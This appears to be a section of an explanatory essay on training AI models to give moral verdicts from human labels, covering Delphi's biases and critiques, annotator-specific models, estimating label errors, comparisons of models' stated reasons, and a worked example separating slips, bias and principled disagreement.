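The public submitted over four million queries to Delphi and found more examples. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports that Delphi accepted spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children but called spending $15 billion wasteful. More seriously, users easily obtained racist, sexist and pro-genocidal verdicts, and the website added a disclaimer within days. Nautilus' *AI Is Already Making Moral Choices for Us* notes that Delphi judged "becoming a robot" bad but "becoming a cyborg" acceptable. Such examples don't show how common the failures were, since people share the most striking ones.

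In a more systematic test, Jiang and colleagues combined 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 social groups to make about 8,000 statements, such as "poor people have the right to own property". They counted every failure to agree as a sign of bias. Delphi failed to agree with 1.3% of the statements overall, and with 6.1% of those about groups defined by wealth or class. It agreed with every statement about groups defined by gender or sexual orientation.

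When the statements said that people "should have" the right, the overall failure rate fell to 0.2%. Some of the original failures may therefore have described how the world treats poor people rather than endorsed that treatment. The test also covers only explicit statements about rights, so a model could pass it and still judge a poor person's broken promise more harshly than a rich person's.

Jiang and colleagues then paid people to check Delphi's answers to 78,131 queries from the website, many of them about gender, race and other identities. When annotators disagreed about a query, the researchers kept all their answers. Adding these labels to the training data roughly halved the failure rate on the original statements, to 0.7%. The improvement came from new labels on topics where the researchers suspected bias, and the old labels alone would not have produced it.

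Discover's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas* describes a further difficulty with unlawful acts. The researchers thought that being in a hurry should never excuse running a red light, but they were less sure whether an emergency should, or whether feeding hungry children should excuse stealing. In the cases they were less sure about, it is unclear which verdict would count as an error.

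### Whether an average verdict is a moral view

*A Word on Machine Ethics* (Talat, Blix and colleagues, 2021) replies to an early version of the Delphi paper. Its main objection, under the heading "The Tyranny of the Mean", starts from a contest to guess the weight of an ox, where Francis Galton reported in 1907 that the average guess was very close to the true weight. Talat and colleagues argue that this works because an ox has a weight that someone can check, and that treating morality the same way is a category error. Their example is prejudice against Roma people, which most of the population shares in some parts of Europe. A model trained on those people's verdicts could learn the prejudice, which would not be right just because it is common.

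They also reject the claim that Delphi only describes moral opinion. They argue that a system that gives verdicts such as "it's wrong" on any act a user types in is telling people how to behave, whatever its makers intend. Conflicting verdicts are useful for describing what people think, but they are incompatible as guidance. Societies have changed their moral views through dissent and debate, as they did over slavery, but a model's users cannot argue with the people whose verdicts it learned.

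In the revised paper, Jiang and colleagues compare Delphi to the World Values Survey, which reports moral opinions without endorsing them. They also deny that contradictory inputs are a problem in principle. In 1951, the philosopher John Rawls proposed collecting many people's judgments and looking for principles that explain them. He later added that the principles should also correct the judgments. This process of mutual adjustment, called reflective equilibrium, starts from inconsistent intuitions and aims for a consistent result. Jiang and colleagues take no side on whether moral truths exist. Averaging might approach such truths if they exist, as it did with the ox, and otherwise it describes shared opinion.

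They are right that inconsistent inputs can still lead to a consistent result. But in reflective equilibrium, someone who finds a conflict between a principle and a verdict can give up either one. Training changes the network but not the labels, so it has no equivalent of withdrawing a verdict. Jiang and colleagues concede that Delphi does not resolve inconsistencies the way these theories require.

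The comparison with a survey is weaker because a survey publishes the share of people who gave each answer, while Delphi gives only one verdict. Its users can't tell a unanimous judgment from a narrow majority. Jiang and colleagues suggest models that output a range of moral opinions as future work. Such a model would largely meet this objection, but not the one about prejudice.

*Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), a later journal version of the project's work, notes that millions of people already use AI systems as decision aids.

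### Disagreement that a model can predict

If disagreement between annotators were only noise, knowing who gave a label would not help predict it. In *Learning Moral Diversity*, Ren, Mitchell and Roughan (2026) tested this on about 35,000 tweets, most labelled by three or four of 23 trained annotators. The labels record which moral concerns a tweet expresses, such as care, fairness or loyalty, not whether an act is wrong. For each concern, an annotator could mark a virtue (such as care), a vice (such as harm) or neither.

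Ren and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, an older language model, and added a layer with separate parameters for each annotator. The simpler version adjusts the model's scores for tweet i according to who is labelling it:

scores for annotator j = shared scores for tweet i + Bⱼ.

Bⱼ consists of three numbers, which represent how readily annotator j uses each of the three possible labels. The more flexible version gives each annotator a separate set of weights on 256 features of the tweet, so two annotators can respond differently to the same content.

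On individual labels for new tweets, ordinary BERT had an average F1 score of 62.6 out of 100. The simpler layer raised it to 66.8, and the flexible one to 72.8. The largest gain was for purity, from 56.3 to 72.9. Random slips can't explain these gains, because a person's past slips don't help predict which tweet they will slip on next.

However, predictable disagreement is not necessarily moral disagreement. When Ren and colleagues replaced the simpler layer's learned numbers with a record of how often each annotator used each label, the layer performed about as well. So much of the first gain may reflect differences in how cautious annotators are about applying a label. The further gain from the flexible layer suggests that annotators also interpret particular content differently, but this could equally come from a consistent prejudice or a sincere view.

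When Ren and colleagues averaged the flexible layer's predictions for all 23 annotators to predict a tweet's combined label, it scored substantially lower than ordinary BERT. They attribute this to annotators having labelled different topics, so the model had to guess how people would respond to tweets unlike any they had seen. The comparison also favoured ordinary BERT, which the researchers had trained directly on the combined labels for this test. The simpler layer did about as well as ordinary BERT, so modelling individuals does not always make the combined prediction worse.

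### Moral content that annotators missed

Another 2025 result seems to support the hope that models can overcome errors in their training labels. *Beyond Human Judgment* (Skorski and Landowska, 2025) compared three large language models with nearly 700 annotators on more than 100,000 texts from social media, news and forums. The task was again to detect moral concerns.

Instead of taking the majority label as correct, they estimated the truth and each annotator's reliability together. For each text,

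P(truth is k) ∝ (share of texts where the truth is k) × Πⱼ P(annotator j gives label yⱼ, if the truth is k).

Accounting for annotators' error rates can reverse the majority verdict. On average, the annotators missed moral content 52.7% of the time when it was present and reported it 10.1% of the time when it was absent. If half of all texts contain a certain moral concern and one of three annotators with these error rates reports it, the probability that it is present is 62%, because misses are much more common than false alarms. If only a fifth of texts contain it, the probability is 29%.

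By this standard, the models missed 19.4% of moral content and raised false alarms 16.1% of the time. They typically ranked among the best quarter of annotators. Skorski and Landowska also selected posts where a model had found much more moral content than the annotators had, and an independent expert judged the model right on most of them. In one of these posts, the writer asked whether the French president should remove "the Algerian dictator", and no annotator had marked any moral concern.

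The study does not show that training cleans labels, because Skorski and Landowska prompted the models rather than training them on these annotations. The 52.7% also depends on how they estimated the true labels. In earlier work they had counted a concern as present if even one annotator reported it, and the models then missed more than expected. Under either rule, an annotator who reserves "moral" for strong language will appear to miss moral concerns, even after reading every text carefully.

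### The same verdict for different reasons

Two models can give the same verdicts and still have learned different rules. Most evaluations would not reveal the difference. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers on the ethical competence of language models and found that these papers focus mainly on whether models match human judgments.

In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) therefore asked for reasons as well as verdicts. They selected 500 cases from ETHICS, and three people from a pool of five judged each one. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2, all since superseded, matched the majority verdict on 88 to 89% of cases.

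The reasons differed most for cases about duties and excuses. In one, someone at a toll booth is asked about paying and says they don't have to because they stole the car. All the annotators and models rejected the excuse, but two of the three annotators called it irrelevant to the duty to pay, while every model chose "morally wrong". Across all such cases, annotators chose "irrelevant" most often, 38% of the time, while the three leading models chose "morally wrong" 57% of the time. Among the principles named, keeping promises was much less common in the models' answers than in people's, and harm, respect and justice were more common.

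These reasons could lead to different verdicts on new cases. If breaking a promise is wrong because it is disrespectful, a polite apology in advance might make it acceptable. If it is wrong because someone relied on the promise, the apology may not help.

But people also differed from each other in the reasons they gave. On everyday cases, the principles that two annotators chose had an average overlap of 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.35 for an annotator and a model. The overlap between leading models was much higher, at 0.69. The models may therefore use a narrower range of moral principles than even five people with similar backgrounds. The study compares only stated reasons, and a model's explanation may not describe how it reached its verdict.

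### A worked example with three sources of contradiction

The mechanisms from earlier sections can now be applied to one invented dataset of broken promises. A hundred annotators label many different accounts, and each account gets one label. The labels have three sources of contradiction:

- In 10% of cases, whatever the account, the annotator slips and gives the opposite of the intended verdict.
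- Everyone excuses locals who had a good reason to break a promise. When an outsider had an equally good reason, annotators still intend "wrong" in 70% of cases.
- Annotators disagree about whether a promise to someone who has since died is binding. On principle, 55 say that breaking it is wrong and 45 say that it is acceptable.

Slips lower the share labelled "wrong" from 70% to 66% (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1) for outsiders with a good reason, and from 55% to 54% (0.55 × 0.9 + 0.45 × 0.1) for promises to the dead. The table shows roughly what four kinds of model would do. Its last three columns assume training stops after the model learns all the shared patterns but before it memorizes individual labels.

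| Account of a broken promise | Interpolation: new accounts called "wrong" | Likeliest answer | Robust loss (q = 0.7): probability of "wrong" | Likeliest answer for each annotator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No excuse | 90% | "Wrong" | 99.9% | 100 say "wrong" |
| Local with a good reason | 10% | "Acceptable" | 0.1% | 100 say "acceptable" |
| Outsider with a good reason | 66% | "Wrong" | 90% | 100 say "wrong" |
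| Promise to someone now dead | 54% | "Wrong" | 63% | 55 say "wrong", 45 "acceptable" |

The figures for interpolation are based on the assumption that the network behaves like the samplers in Nakkiran and Bansal's experiments. Such a network reproduces all three contradictions on new accounts, including the slips.

Taking the most likely answer makes the model perfectly consistent and removes the slips. It also extends a bias from 70% of the outsiders to all of them and erases the view of 45 annotators.

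The robust loss in the table is generalized cross-entropy. Absolute error would eventually make the model confident of every majority answer, but more slowly when the labels are closely split. If a share s of the labels says "wrong" and the model gives "wrong" probability p, the average push towards "wrong" is proportional to (2s − 1)p(1 − p). For the same p, this push is a tenth as strong at s = 0.54 as at s = 0.9, so training may end before the model becomes confident about the disputed question.

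Only the model trained with annotator identities both removes the slips and keeps the split over promises to the dead. It doesn't correct the bias against outsiders, because every annotator condemns them more often than not. If 70 annotators had always condemned outsiders and 30 never had, this model would show a 70 to 30 split, and the bias would look exactly like a disagreement of principle.

Stopping training early could avoid the bias, because the network learns the effect of having a good reason before it learns to treat outsiders differently. If 900 locals and 100 outsiders had good reasons, the labels initially push the weight for having a good reason towards "acceptable" with a total strength of 344, and the weight for being an outsider towards "wrong" with a strength of only 16. For a while, the network therefore labels outsiders with good reasons "acceptable" too. But stopping then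 would also discard any sound distinction that affects as few accounts, and an engineer using the annotators' own labels for validation would see no reason to stop.

### Why simplicity does not separate values from errors

The dataset's description called the treatment of outsiders a bias and the dispute about the dead a difference of principle, but the labels don't record this distinction. Annotators who sincerely thought that an outsider's reasons usually count for less could produce the same 66%.

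This is a case of the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann raised about dividing behaviour into values and errors. Formally, let π be everything a person would do in every possible situation, R the person's values, and p a planner, meaning the process that turns values into action, including any biases. An explanation of the behaviour is any pair for which

p(R) = π.

Three simple pairs always satisfy this. In the two described earlier, the person either values exactly what they do or has reversed values and acts against them. In the third, the person values nothing and the planner produces the behaviour by habit.

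A preference for simplicity cannot rule out these three pairs of planner and values. A planner and its values together determine the behaviour, so no pair can have a description much shorter than the shortest description of the behaviour itself. Each of the three pairs needs only that description and a few fixed instructions, so it is almost as simple as any explanation can be. More observations do not help either, because all the pairs predict the same behaviour in every situation.

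Annotators may give biased verdicts because they value outsiders' reasons less, or because they value everyone's reasons equally but make a particular mistake about outsiders. The second explanation is unlikely to be shorter, since it has to specify the same pattern and also mark it as a mistake.

A model can still predict what annotators will say. The problem arises only when someone wants it to give the verdicts they should have given instead.

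### Saying which influences are errors

One reply is to accept that the labels cannot identify errors and to add an explicit assumption about what counts as one. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg's proposal for allocating kidneys does this by asking people which features of a patient should count. If people say that race should not affect who gets a kidney, any effect of race on their choices is an error by their own standards.

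In the formula that Boerstler and colleagues fitted to such choices, each feature has a weight β. An engineer could fit all the weights and then set the one for race to zero. Leaving race out from the beginning is worse, because correlated features, such as where the patient lives, may then absorb its effect.

In the promise example, annotators could say whether being an outsider should matter. If 90 of the 100 say no, the engineer has grounds for treating the pattern as a bias. Only 15.6% of all the accounts with a good reason are labeled "wrong", so a model that ignored whether someone is an outsider would most likely answer "acceptable" for everyone. If the same annotators were asked whether a promise to the dead is binding, they would split about 55 to 45 again, which gives the engineer no reason to correct either side.

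The method is only as good as the answers to these questions. An openly prejudiced community will say that outsiders should count for less. Some features also matter only in some cases. For example, a person's nationality is irrelevant to most promises but relevant to a promise of help with a visa. And when someone gives a verdict without reading the whole account, there is no feature to set to zero.

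### Using people's own corrections

Engineers could instead let annotators correct their own verdicts. Participants in *Fallible but improvable* became more consistent when they saw two equivalent cases side by side. Engineers could likewise show annotators a local and an outsider who broke the same promise for the same reason, then train the model on the revised verdicts.

The model's most likely answer would change only if the share of annotators who intend "wrong" for the outsider fell from 70% to below half, which would require more than two in seven of the biased verdicts to change. If few people changed their verdict on promises to the dead after similar reflection, the two patterns would then look different in the data.

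This could go wrong in several ways. People might remove the inconsistency by condemning the local as well, or they might give the answer they think the researchers want. And no one will design a pair to expose a bias they don't suspect.

Armstrong and Mindermann's argument also applies to revised verdicts, because they too are behaviour. Treating a revision as a correction assumes that judgments made after comparing cases deserve more weight than first reactions. This is a much weaker assumption than assuming a list of correct verdicts, and people who regard their own haste and favouritism as distortions would probably accept it. But if the annotators still divide 55 to 45 after careful reflection, the assumption gives no reason to replace their disagreement with a single verdict.
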